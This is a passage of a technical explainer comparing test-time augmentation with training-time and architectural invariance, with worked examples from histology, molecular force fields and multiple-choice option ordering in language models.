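# Test-Time Augmentation versus Learned Invariance

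## Symmetries, invariant models and averaging over transformed inputs

Many machine-learning models give different answers to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Test-time augmentation leaves the trained model unchanged, runs it on several altered copies of an input, and combines the answers. With learned invariance, engineers train or build the model to give the same answer despite such differences, so one run is enough.

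Tissue on a microscope slide has no top or bottom, so a classifier that names the tissue type in a small photograph of a stained slide should give the same label when the photograph is turned by 90 degrees. In practice, the label often changes. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen image networks on such photographs in eight positions, the four quarter-turns with and without mirroring. On a benchmark with 31 tissue types, general-purpose networks labelled 17% of photographs differently when their outputs for all eight positions were pooled than when they used only the original. At least that share of photographs therefore changed label in one or more positions. For networks pretrained on tissue images, the pooled and original labels differed on 4.4% of photographs.

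A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions, and its final layer divides that space into regions, one per label. Eight orientations of a photograph give a cluster of eight nearby points. The label changes with the slide's orientation only if a boundary runs through the cluster. Chen and colleagues found the clusters about equally tight in both kinds of network. The tissue networks changed their labels less because their clusters were further from the boundaries.

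The same fault appears in medical imaging, where mistakes are more serious. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built networks that told melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. Rotating or mirroring the photograph, or changing its brightness or contrast, moved the prediction across the threshold for medical action for 16 of the 101 lesions in one test set, even though the training data had included rotated copies. Keremis, Vrochidou and Papakostas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models*, tested thirty models on everyday pictures and found marked weakness to rotation in both convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another.

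### Groups, orbits and two kinds of symmetry

A set of transformations is a group if applying any two of them in sequence is equivalent to applying a single member of the set, and if every member has an inverse in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, a 270-degree rotation undoes a 90-degree rotation in the same direction. Adding mirror images gives a group of eight transformations, called D4. The size of a group is written |G|, so |G| is 4 for the rotations and 8 for D4. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under D4, most photographs have an orbit of eight images, while a blank square has an orbit of one.

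A model f is invariant if it gives the same output for every version in the orbit, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for each transformation g and input x. It is equivariant if its output transforms along with the input, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged.

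Whether a task calls for invariance or equivariance depends on its output. A tissue label should stay the same when the photograph is rotated, so the task is invariant. If the network marks which pixels belong to a tumour, the marked area should rotate with the photograph, which makes the task equivariant.

The 24 possible reorderings of four multiple-choice options also form a group. The text of the chosen option should be invariant, but its letter should be equivariant, so if the right answer moves from second place to fourth, "B" should become "D". Combining answers across orderings therefore requires translating each letter back to the option it stood for. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) omitted this step on a set of four-option science questions, and a vote over 16 orderings scored 24.4%, about what guessing would give.

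For molecules, the transformations are rotations in three dimensions. A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, so a model of the energy should be invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms are vectors, which should rotate with the molecule. The group of rotations is infinite, so no one can run a model on every rotated copy of a molecule.

### Three remedies and when each one costs

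Averaging at inference, that is, at the moment of use, leaves the model as it is. The user makes one copy of the input for each chosen transformation, runs the model on every copy, reverses the transformation on each output if the task is equivariant, and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·f(g·x), summed over every g in G.

For an invariant task the g⁻¹ drops out. When the sum covers a whole group, the result is exactly symmetric, because transforming the input only reorders the terms. When the group is infinite or too large to sum over, the user samples some members at random. For molecules, the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* averages over randomly sampled rotations, rotating each prediction back before adding it in. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no extra data and no access to the training process. However, each extra view takes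 a full forward pass, or one complete run of the network, according to *Test Time Augmentation (TTA)*, a guide that accompanies the image-augmentation library Albumentations. Averaging over D4 therefore takes eight times the computation for every query.

Training-time augmentation shows the network a randomly altered version of an example at each step, paired with the correct answer for that version, and the network gradually learns to disregard the alteration. Chen and colleagues, for instance, applied random quarter-turns and reflections along with crops, blur and colour shifts when they retrained their general-purpose networks on tissue. A related method uses no labels and trains the network to produce matching outputs for two altered views of the same picture. Both methods require extra computation only during training, and each later query takes a single pass. However, *Measuring the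 Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) notes that augmentation encourages invariance on the training distribution but does not enforce it.

The remaining remedy builds the symmetry into the layers. An ordinary convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the picture and records how well each spot matches it. If the picture shifts, the record shifts too, so the layer is equivariant to shifts even before training. It is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges will miss the same edge after a quarter-turn. Cohen and Welling's group convolution applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, and keeps a record for each. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, each record turns and moves one place along the cycle of four. Later layers slide their filters over positions and orientations together, which preserves the symmetry,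 and a last step that pools over the orientations can make the output invariant. The symmetry holds for any weights, trained or untrained. The drawback is that someone has to know the symmetry beforehand and write layers that respect it, and the method does not help an existing conventional network.

Engineers combined these remedies early on. The convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a competition to sort photographs into a thousand classes, trained on random crops of each picture and their mirror images. At test time it averaged its predictions over ten patches from each photograph (the four corners, the centre, and the reflections of those five). Later ImageNet networks copied the procedure and added rescaled versions, though papers usually mentioned it only as a side detail (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020, *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*). Averaging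 a function over a group to make it invariant is an older idea, and Cohen and Welling cite work on it from 2006 and 2007.

### Exact groups and looser sets

The argument that averaging gives exact symmetry requires the transformations to form a group, as quarter-turns and permutations do. The ten crops used in 2012 do not form one, because a crop discards the edge of the picture and no second crop restores it. Rotations of up to 5 degrees do not either, since two in a row can make 10. Brightening a photograph can turn pale areas pure white, and darkening it afterwards does not recover them. Paraphrases of a question also have no exact inverse. There is often good reason to average over these sets anyway, but it follows only that the averaged output is steadier than a single one. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, accordingly call a model averaged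 over a limited range of angles only approximately invariant.

Rotations through every angle form a group, but a digital image is a grid of pixels, and rotating it by 30 degrees requires interpolating values between grid points, which can introduce artefacts. The classifier in *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026), which separates real from spurious detections in images from the Roman space telescope, averages over only the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, partly to avoid these artefacts. The sky has no preferred orientation, so this choice leaves out rotations that are also valid symmetries.

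A transformation belongs in the set only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, whether or not the set is a group. Benton and colleagues give the standard counterexample of a handwritten 6, which can be rotated somewhat but eventually becomes a 9. They also built a task in which the label was the angle of a rotated face, for which a rotation-invariant model is useless. Quarter-turns suit tissue and satellite images, but ordinary photographs have a usual upright orientation, and the Albumentations guide advises against flipping them top to bottom. Reordering answer options is harmless unless one option refers to others by their labels, as in "both A and B".

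Looser sets of transformations can also change the correct answer, though less obviously. Crops of an ImageNet picture labelled "palace" can fill the frame with the roof, and Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging moved the answer to "dome". Tahmasebi and Weber had a language model reword descriptions of graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The rewordings still described the same graph 88% of the time at 12 nodes and 67% of the time at 24 nodes. Averaging over all the rewordings therefore includes answers about different graphs.

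### The base model and the averaged predictor

When a system averages predictions over transformed inputs, a claim that it is invariant needs to specify whether it describes the base model or the averaged predictor. The base model is the network run once on one version of the input. The averaged predictor runs the same network on transformed copies of the input and averages the outputs. The two share every weight but can behave very differently. Tahmasebi and Weber asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to count the edges in 16-node graphs, each written in 16 equivalent ways by renaming nodes and reordering edges. For every graph, the single-pass answer varied across the 16 versions. An average over all possible rewritings would give one answer per graph, however the user wrote it, but a single query to Llama would still give an answer that depended on the names of the nodes.

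For discrete answers, such as labels or options, the flip rate measures this fault in the base model as the share of inputs on which the answer changes somewhere on the orbit, after any needed translation back. In *Maya a1* (2026), a decision model that scores all the options in a single pass changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when only the order of the options changed. The rate depends on how much of the orbit is tested. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses only the cyclic rotations, which for four options means 4 of the 24 orders, and *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) uses six orderings per item for its 18 models. A flip rate from a sample of orders tends to be lower than the rate over all of them, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues count only the inputs where the pooled label overturns the original one, so their 17% is a lower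 bound.

A flip rate is not useful for forces and other continuous outputs, because two predictions almost never match to the last decimal. The equivalent measure is the equivariance error, which is how far the base model's output departs from exact symmetry before any averaging. For a molecule, a tester predicts the forces, rotates the molecule, predicts the forces again, rotates the second set back and measures the difference between the two sets. A network with exact rotational symmetry in its layers has an error of zero, up to rounding.

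Both quantities describe consistency, and a consistent model can be wrong. One that answers "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero.

### Where the supporters of each remedy disagree

The most obvious dispute is over computation. Eight passes for a tissue photograph may be tolerable, but a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, so the case for averaging depends on a small random sample doing nearly as well as the whole orbit. Those who prefer to train or build the symmetry into the model object that averaging multiplies the computation for every query, even if only by a small factor, whereas the extra computation their approach needs does not recur.

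They also disagree about accuracy. Averaging can correct wrong answers but also overturn right ones, and they dispute which happens more often and for what kinds of model. A third dispute is about worst cases. A mean over a few random rotations may be accurate on typical inputs and still fail at one particular angle, which an adversary could choose or which could come up by chance.

The averaged predictor's results alone don't show whether the base model learned the symmetry or changes its prediction on half its inputs when they are transformed. Defenders of averaging reply that users receive the averaged answer, so that is the one to judge. Critics point out that a later user may drop the averaging to save money or build another system on the base model alone.

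## The case for averaging at inference

Averaging needs only a model's outputs, so it works on a frozen network that someone else trained. In *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*, Foit, Hogg and Villar (2025) argue that this answers the standard objections that symmetric models constrain the architecture and complicate training. When the transformation group is small, they see no reason to accept a model that breaks a known symmetry. They support this position with a short proof that the average is exactly symmetric and an identity for how much squared error averaging removes.

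### Why the average is exactly symmetric

For an invariant task, the averaged predictor is f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x). If a user transforms the input by some member h of the group before submitting it, then

f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gh·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g′·x) = f̄(x), where g′ = gh.

The middle step holds because G is a group, so as g ranges over G, gh takes each value in G exactly once. With quarter-turns, the copies of an upright photograph sit at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the photograph is already turned by 90 degrees, its copies sit at 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees. These are the same four pictures in a different order, so the sum is unchanged.

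For the equivariant average, which also applies g⁻¹ to each output, writing u = gh gives g⁻¹ = h·u⁻¹, so

f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·f(gh·x) = (1/|G|) Σ h·u⁻¹·f(u·x) = h·f̄(x).

The h can move outside the sum as long as it acts linearly on the outputs, as a rotation does on force vectors.

Neither argument uses any property of f. Averaging would make even an untrained network exactly symmetric, though its predictions would still be useless. In *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022) found a practical advantage in this, because the invariance a network learns from augmented training data depends on how expressive the network is, while the invariance from averaging does not.

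### Sets that are not closed

The proof fails if gh can fall outside the set. Benton and colleagues work through the case of averaging over rotations between −90 and 90 degrees. For an upright picture, the average covers that range. For the same picture turned by 90 degrees, it covers rotations of the original from 0 to 180 degrees. The two averages share only half their views, so they need not be equal.

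Random crops fail in the same way. If someone trims the left edge from a photograph before submitting it, some crops of the original contain that edge but no crop of the trimmed version does. Averages over such sets are often steady anyway. Benton and colleagues explain that a network trained on the same rotated copies with the right labels already gives similar answers on most of them. In that case, the steadiness comes largely from what the base model learned.

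Averaging over a finite group does not give exact symmetry when the task's symmetry is continuous. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) averaged a plain network over the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron, a solid with 20 faces, onto itself. The averaged network was exactly symmetric under those rotations because they form a group. For the rotations in between, a symmetry error of about 0.012 remained, compared with roughly 10⁻⁷ for a network with the symmetry built into its layers, and inference took about 85 times as much compute. For a finite group G, approximate symmetry takes far fewer passes than the |G| needed to average over every element, according to *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025).

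Some groups cannot be averaged over uniformly, even in principle. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the drag on a body from its diameter and the density and speed of the fluid. The model should predict the same physical force whether the inputs are in metres or centimetres. Changes of unit form a group, but the conversion factors range over all positive numbers, and no uniform distribution covers them. Most of the rescaled inputs would also lie far from the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried several substitutes. One of these, averaging over a few standard forms of each input, gave no consistent improvement except on test data unlike the training data, where the error fell by orders of magnitude. Models they trained directly on invariant quantities did as well as or better than an unconstrained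 model symmetrized afterwards.

### What the average does to the error

Averaging a model's predictions over a symmetry group makes them exactly symmetric. This cannot increase expected squared error if the correct answer has the same symmetry and all transformed versions of an input are equally likely.

Consider one orbit of an invariant task, with correct answer y. Let p_g be the base model's output on version g, and p̄ the mean of those outputs. Write each error as p_g − y = (p̄ − y) + (p_g − p̄), then square it and average over the orbit:

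(1/|G|) Σ (p_g − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/|G|) Σ (p_g − p̄)².

The cross term disappears because the deviations p_g − p̄ sum to zero. The left side is the base model's mean squared error, and the right side is the averaged predictor's error plus the variance of the base model's outputs over the orbit. Averaging removes exactly that variance, so it can never increase the squared error.

In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved the general form, which covers equivariant tasks, noisy labels and infinite groups that have a uniform distribution. They noted that it applies to test-time augmentation whatever function the model has learned. They also proved that f̄ is the invariant function closest to f in mean square, though f itself may be some way from the true function.

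Two classifiers illustrate the identity. Each assigns a probability to the correct class, ideally 1, for one photograph at each of four rotations.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean | Squared error, one pass | Squared error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.206 | 0.106 |
| Model B | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

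Model A's squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.7225 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.206. Model B's squared error is 0.325², or 0.106, at every rotation. The gap, 0.101 when calculated from unrounded values, equals the variance of A's four outputs. Averaging doesn't change B's output, but it gives A the same output as B and so the same error of 0.106, which remains because the mean is too low.

The same example also illustrates why the second condition matters. If every photograph arrived at 0 degrees, running model A once would give a squared error of 0.0025, and averaging would raise it to 0.106.

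The size of the variance depends on how much of the symmetry the base model has already learned. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the expected gain from averaging for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. With d inputs, n training examples (n greater than d + 1) and label noise of variance σ², the gain is σ²·a/(n − d − 1), where a is the number of free weights that the symmetry eliminates. If the order of ten inputs does not matter, an invariant linear model has one free weight instead of ten, so a = 9. The gain is then 0.09σ² with 111 examples and 0.009σ² with 1,011. With more data, the model learns more of the symmetry, so averaging has less variance to remove. Neural networks do not follow such a simple formula. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) also splits the loss into a bias and a variance over the symmetry group, and notes that the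 variance can grow during training simply because the network's outputs get larger.

For other losses the important property is convexity, meaning that the loss of an average is never greater than the average of the losses. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, proved that under any convex loss, with symmetric data, the averaged predictor's expected loss is no higher than the base model's, though the gain no longer equals the variance. One such loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Model A's cross-entropy is 0.603 on a single pass and 0.393 after averaging the probabilities. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that when predictions are interchangeable, adding one more to the average never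 raises the expected loss under a convex loss.

Accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, has no such guarantee because the classification error is not convex. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 at the four rotations. A single prediction at a random rotation is right three times out of four, but the mean is 0.475, so the averaged prediction is always wrong. Mattei and Garreau averaged predictions from a small network that separated melanomas from benign growths. They switched off random parts of the network for each prediction instead of transforming the image, but the arithmetic is the same. As they added predictions, accuracy rose on the images where the long-run average was right and fell on those where it was wrong, while cross-entropy improved on both.

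### Simulators that someone else had trained

The most direct test of the claim about frozen models comes from physics. Foit and colleagues took published networks that predict the next state of a simulated system from its last few states, and averaged each network's predictions over symmetries of the system without any retraining. They measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always guessing the mean. In a simulation of rod-shaped particles in a fluid, averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.035 at the first predicted step, and from 0.938 to 0.594 ten steps into the prediction.

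They also tried shifting the whole system by one random distance at each step, on grids where whatever leaves one side re-enters at the other. This takes one pass per step, the same as the base model. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, it reduced the error after 50 steps from 0.742 to 0.598, a bigger gain than the eightfold average produced. By the identity above, a single random view should give no gain at a single step, and the first-step error did stay at 0.008. The benefit appeared later, probably because a network whose errors depend on grid position repeats them in the same place at each step, and random shifts spread them out so that they are averaged over successive steps.

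The conditions on the data mattered here as well. Averaging did not help on a simulation of shearing flow, whose equations are symmetric but whose starting states are not. In another simulation, of cold gas moving through hot gas, the gas always flowed the same way in the training data, so Foit and colleagues averaged over shifts but not mirror images. Even then, one random shift raised the error at the first step from 0.142 to 0.171. Averaging eight shifts brought it back to 0.144, and by the fifth step averaging had a lower error than the base model.

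### A network trained through the average

A frozen model is the cheapest case for averaging. Another question is whether averaging can match a network that was designed to be invariant, and *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, by the independent researcher Ahmed Adly, addresses it on an artificial task. Points lie on a ring, which n positive petals and n negative ones divide between them, so turning a point by 360/n degrees leaves its label unchanged. Adly varied n from 1 to 12, flipped 5% of the labels at random, and trained five families of small networks, each with 1,185 parameters:

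- An invariant network that runs on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs, in training and in testing.
- A wrong-symmetry network that does the same with rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle.
- An augmented network that trains on all n copies but runs once on each test point.
- An ordinary network.
- An ordinary network with a penalty on large weights.

Each family's score was the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. In the main experiment, the invariant network needed 400 examples at n = 12 and the ordinary one needed 6,400. The augmented network missed the target at every n from 3 upwards, even with 6,400 examples. Adly then repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and added a test-time orbit average to the augmented network.

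| n | Invariant | Augmented, averaged at test time | Augmented, run once | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 3,200 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | never | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | never | 800 |
| 8 | 800 | 800 | never | 1,600 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 1,600 | never | 3,200 |

In all 245 pairs of runs, the invariant network and the augmented network with test-time averaging had the same accuracy, to the last bit, after each pass through the training data. Adly explains that this had to happen because both networks started with the same weights, used the same optimizer, and trained on a loss computed from the average of their n outputs. They differed only in whether they averaged at test time, so adding that step to the augmented network made them identical.

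The result therefore doesn't show that averaging can rescue a network trained in some other way. The single pass probably failed for a similar reason. When a network is trained through the average, the loss requires its n outputs to be right on average, but not individually. The ordinary network had to be right on single points, and it reached the target at n = 4 with 200 examples, where the augmented network never did. Adly did not test ordinary training-time augmentation, which scores each copy separately. The experiment does establish that the averaging is part of the model, since removing it at test time can ruin a network that was trained through it.

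The wrong-symmetry network had the same parameters, number of copies and computation as the invariant one. In the main experiment it needed 16 times as much data as the ordinary network at n = 3 (800 examples against 50) and four times as much at n = 4, 6 and 8, and it never reached the target at n = 12. Averaging over the wrong angles forces points from petals with opposite labels to share an answer. Adly calls this the cleanest finding, but the statistics are weaker than the abstract suggests. The interval for the comparison with the invariant network excludes zero, but the interval for the comparison with the ordinary network includes it, so only the point estimate supports the claim that a wrong symmetry is worse than none.

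Adly describes the study as exploratory. The task is synthetic and two-dimensional, there were five runs per setting, and the main measure was chosen after a first look at the data. That measure was meant to test the theoretical prediction that an invariant network's data advantage doubles whenever the group doubles in size, which would give a score of 1. The main experiment gave 1.28. The replication gave 0.47, with an interval of −0.63 to 1.72 after allowing for variation between runs. The invariant network also saves data rather than computation. It makes n passes for each example, so the total computation for training is about the same.

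### Learning what to average over

The wrong-symmetry result is a problem for anyone who does not know in advance which transformations preserve the answer. Augerino, a method by Benton and colleagues, learns them from the training data. For each input it draws a random transformation from a range, such as rotations of up to θ degrees in either direction, and adjusts θ along with the network's weights. At test time it averages over several draws from the learned range.

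The training loss alone does not favor a wider range, since a network trained without rotated copies can fit the data just as well. Augerino therefore adds a small reward for wide ranges. As long as the rotations leave the labels unchanged, the loss stays flat and the reward pushes θ up. Once they begin to change labels, the loss rises steeply and θ stops growing. Benton and colleagues tested this on pictures of two video-game characters, with labels that recorded both the character and whether it was upright or upside down. The pictures were up to 45 degrees off vertical, and Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees whether it started too wide or too narrow.

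The gains on ordinary data were modest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy with four copies of each picture and 92.2% with one, against 92.6% for the usual hand-picked augmentations. When predicting an electronic energy level of small molecules, it cut the error from 52.7 to 38.3 thousandths of an electronvolt, though random rotations and shifts chosen by someone who knew the physics did slightly better, at 36.5.

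Augerino uses one range for every input, and it covers only geometric changes and simple adjustments of brightness and contrast. Rommel and colleagues extended the idea to other transformations, including shifts in a signal's frequency, so that it could handle recordings of brain activity during sleep. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, train a second network to predict a range for each picture. No single range of colour changes suits every picture, because changing yellow to green leaves a leaf recognisable but makes a lemon look like a lime. The classifier can stay frozen, which keeps the main attraction of averaging, but the method still requires labelled data and some training.

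### Features inside the network

A critic could still object that averaging makes only a deep network's final output symmetric, not the intermediate features in its layers. Adly concedes that the two networks match exactly because the invariant one averages only its final output, and that the match would not extend to networks that keep equivariant features at every layer.

Averaging at inference loses no symmetry for someone who uses only the answer, and it need not reduce what the model can represent. If the base model is already invariant, its outputs on an orbit are all equal, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging therefore excludes no invariant function that the network could compute. Lyle and colleagues also describe averaging features near the end of the network, by pooling them over the transformed copies and passing the result through the remaining layers.

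The objection is stronger for intermediate layers, where a feature map should rotate with the image. Averaging these maps requires first rotating each copy back, but an ordinary network, unlike one with symmetric layers, has no built-in rule for how its features change when the input rotates. Averaging the outputs doesn't help someone who wants to build on those features.

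## The case for training a model to be invariant

Training on transformed inputs changes a network's weights, so both its internal features and its answers can become stable under those transformations. This approach works with any architecture, and it adds computation once, during training, rather than at every query as test-time augmentation does.

How much computation this saves depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that training a classifier takes as much computation as 700 million queries, and that learning the symmetry doubles that. Averaging over eight views adds seven passes to every query, so the longer training saves computation overall after 100 million queries. A hospital's tissue classifier might never reach that number, while a popular consumer product would pass it quickly. Molecular simulation benefits especially, since a simulation may run the network at millions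 of time steps. These steps cannot run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the last.

Training for invariance also leaves designers free to choose the architecture. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, point to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Its designers dropped the equivariant layers of AlphaFold 2, and many other scientific models have since taken the same approach.

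### Random copies and consistency penalties

Each step of training-time augmentation reduces the loss on one randomly transformed copy of an input, so over many steps training reduces the average loss over all of the input's possible transformed copies.

For an invariant task with squared error, that average splits into the same two terms as before:

(1/|G|) Σ (f(g·x) − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + V

Here p̄ is the mean of the outputs over the orbit and V is their variance. Orbit averaging removes V at inference. Training with augmentation leaves V in the loss, so the network can lower its loss by producing similar outputs for every version of the input.

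A consistency penalty puts more weight on V. Each step draws two transformations, g and g′, and adds a charge for the difference between the two outputs:

(f(g·x) − y)² + λ (f(g·x) − f(g′·x))²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. When g and g′ are independent draws, the squared difference averages 2V, so the average total loss is (p̄ − y)² + (1 + 2λ)V. The uneven model A and the steady model B from the earlier example show the effect.

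| Training loss | Weight on V | Loss for model A | Loss for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the averaged output | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Random copies | 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Random copies plus a penalty with λ = 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The top row is the kind of loss Adly used in the ring experiment. It does not favour model B over model A, but ordinary augmentation does.

The penalty term does not contain y, so unlabelled photographs can contribute to it. This is useful in medicine, where labelling an image may take a pathologist's time. However, a network that gives the same output for every input has a penalty of zero. The labelled term has to stay in the loss to prevent such constant outputs, and if λ is too large, the network's outputs may be consistent but mediocre.

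### Option order and irrelevant changes to a prompt

The same penalty can be used on a language model whose answer depends on the order of multiple-choice options. A trainer shows the model one question with its options in two random orders, matches each letter to the text of its option, and penalizes the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 when it is listed second and 0.4 when it is listed last. The squared difference, 0.09, is added to the loss. Without the matching step, the penalty would reward the model for answering "B" both times.

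Training can cover all 24 orders of four options. Ten options have 3.6 million, and the model must then generalize from a small sample.

Many irrelevant changes to a prompt, such as a greeting, new formatting or a guess at the answer, do not form a mathematical group. Consistency training handles them by recording the model's answer to the plain prompt and training the model to give the same answer to the changed prompt. This needs no labels, but if the answer to the plain prompt is wrong, the model is trained to repeat the error. A lower flip rate after such training is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, which needs to be tested separately.

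### Learning how the features transform

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes TransIP, a system that predicts the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise calculate with much slower quantum-mechanical methods. An ordinary network has no rule for how its features change when the input rotates, so the researchers train a small second network to supply one.

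The main network f is a transformer that reads each atom as one token and turns a molecule m into a list of numbers, its embedding f(m). The second network, T, takes a rotation g and the embedding f(m) and predicts the embedding of the rotated molecule. The training loss compares this prediction with what f produces when it reads the rotated molecule:

L_latent = ‖f(g·m) − T(g, f(m))‖²

This is a consistency penalty on the features, which may change when the molecule rotates as long as T can predict the change. The total loss is a weighted sum of the energy error (weight 5), the force error (15) and this penalty (5). After training, T is no longer needed, and a prediction takes one pass through f.

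Elhag and colleagues compared this with an otherwise similar transformer trained on randomly rotated molecules, using the public OMol25 dataset. They measured force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å), where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. After five passes through one million molecules, a network with 14 million parameters had a force error of 255 with the latent loss and 600 with augmentation alone. With four million molecules, the force errors were much closer, at 147 and 180, and the energy errors were almost equal, at 22.3 and 23.5 meV per atom. For a small network, then, more data gave much of the same benefit as the latent loss.

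Larger networks behaved differently. The table gives force errors in meV/Å after short training runs on the four-million set.

| Parameters | Random rotations only | With the latent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

Elhag and colleagues suggest that augmentation alone does not guide large networks well enough. But the networks were trained for only five passes over the same data, so the larger ones may have done worse because they were still far from fully trained. The comparison shows that the latent loss speeds up learning, but not how the two methods would compare after full training.

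The long runs, of 80 passes, were compared only with equivariant networks. The largest TransIP model had an energy error of 1.60 meV per atom, better than the 1.89 of a small version of eSEN, a network with rotational symmetry built into its layers. Its force error was 14.7, worse than the small eSEN's 11.1 and a medium-sized eSEN's 6.8. TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second and the small eSEN 15,000. For these runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave the transformer the distances between atoms, which do not change when a molecule turns, so some of the symmetry came from the inputs.

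They also tested whether the features had learned the kind of rule T should encourage. They embedded 100 molecules before and after the same rotation, then looked for a single matrix, a rotation or reflection of the embedding space, that would map every molecule's first embedding to its second. One matrix accounted for most of the change, so the features of different molecules turn in roughly the same way. This makes them easier to build on than the features of an ordinary network.

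### Which symmetries a network can learn

Whether training can teach a symmetry depends partly on how many transformed copies are needed to cover the orbit. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate this number for models of atoms. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, so neighboring copies should be no further apart than that.

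| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |
| Shifts in open space | infinitely many |

For rotations, they place the farthest important atom 4 ångströms from the centre and divide the area of the sphere it can reach, 4π × 4², by 0.1², which gives about 20,000 patches. This leaves out the molecule's spin about the line joining the centre to that atom. Counting the spin at the same resolution multiplies the total by about 250, to some five million orientations. Even that is less daunting than it looks, because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, and each one gives the network some information about rotation.

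Atoms can be ordered in too many ways for a model to learn invariance to their order from examples. Almost all current models of this type therefore build in the symmetries of reordering and shifting, and leave at most rotation and inversion to training. TransIP, for example, subtracts the molecule's centre from the coordinates and treats the atoms as an unordered set. In this field, "learned invariance" usually means that the model learns rotational invariance while the other symmetries are built in.

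Some physical rules do not fit the method. Forces should conserve energy, for example, but Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to express that as transformed copies of the data. A network that predicts forces directly has to learn the rule from similar structures in the training set.

Estimating difficulty by counting copies is pessimistic because it assumes a network must learn each orientation almost separately. A network may need far fewer copies if its architecture contains operations that suit the symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this with a very small transformer, two blocks with one attention head each, that classified three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. They varied the transformations and the number of copies of each shape.

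The transformer learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. On ModelNet10, a set of shapes from ten kinds of object, it had more trouble when the training combined these transformations. Stretches and shears, which change the angles within a shape, required many more copies, and accuracy was still lower. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained only on small transformations and tested on larger ones, the invariance carried over to a useful extent, though shifts were the hardest case. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling, fell almost to the accuracy of random guessing on large shifts.

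They then looked inside networks trained with 16 copies per shape to see how they did it:

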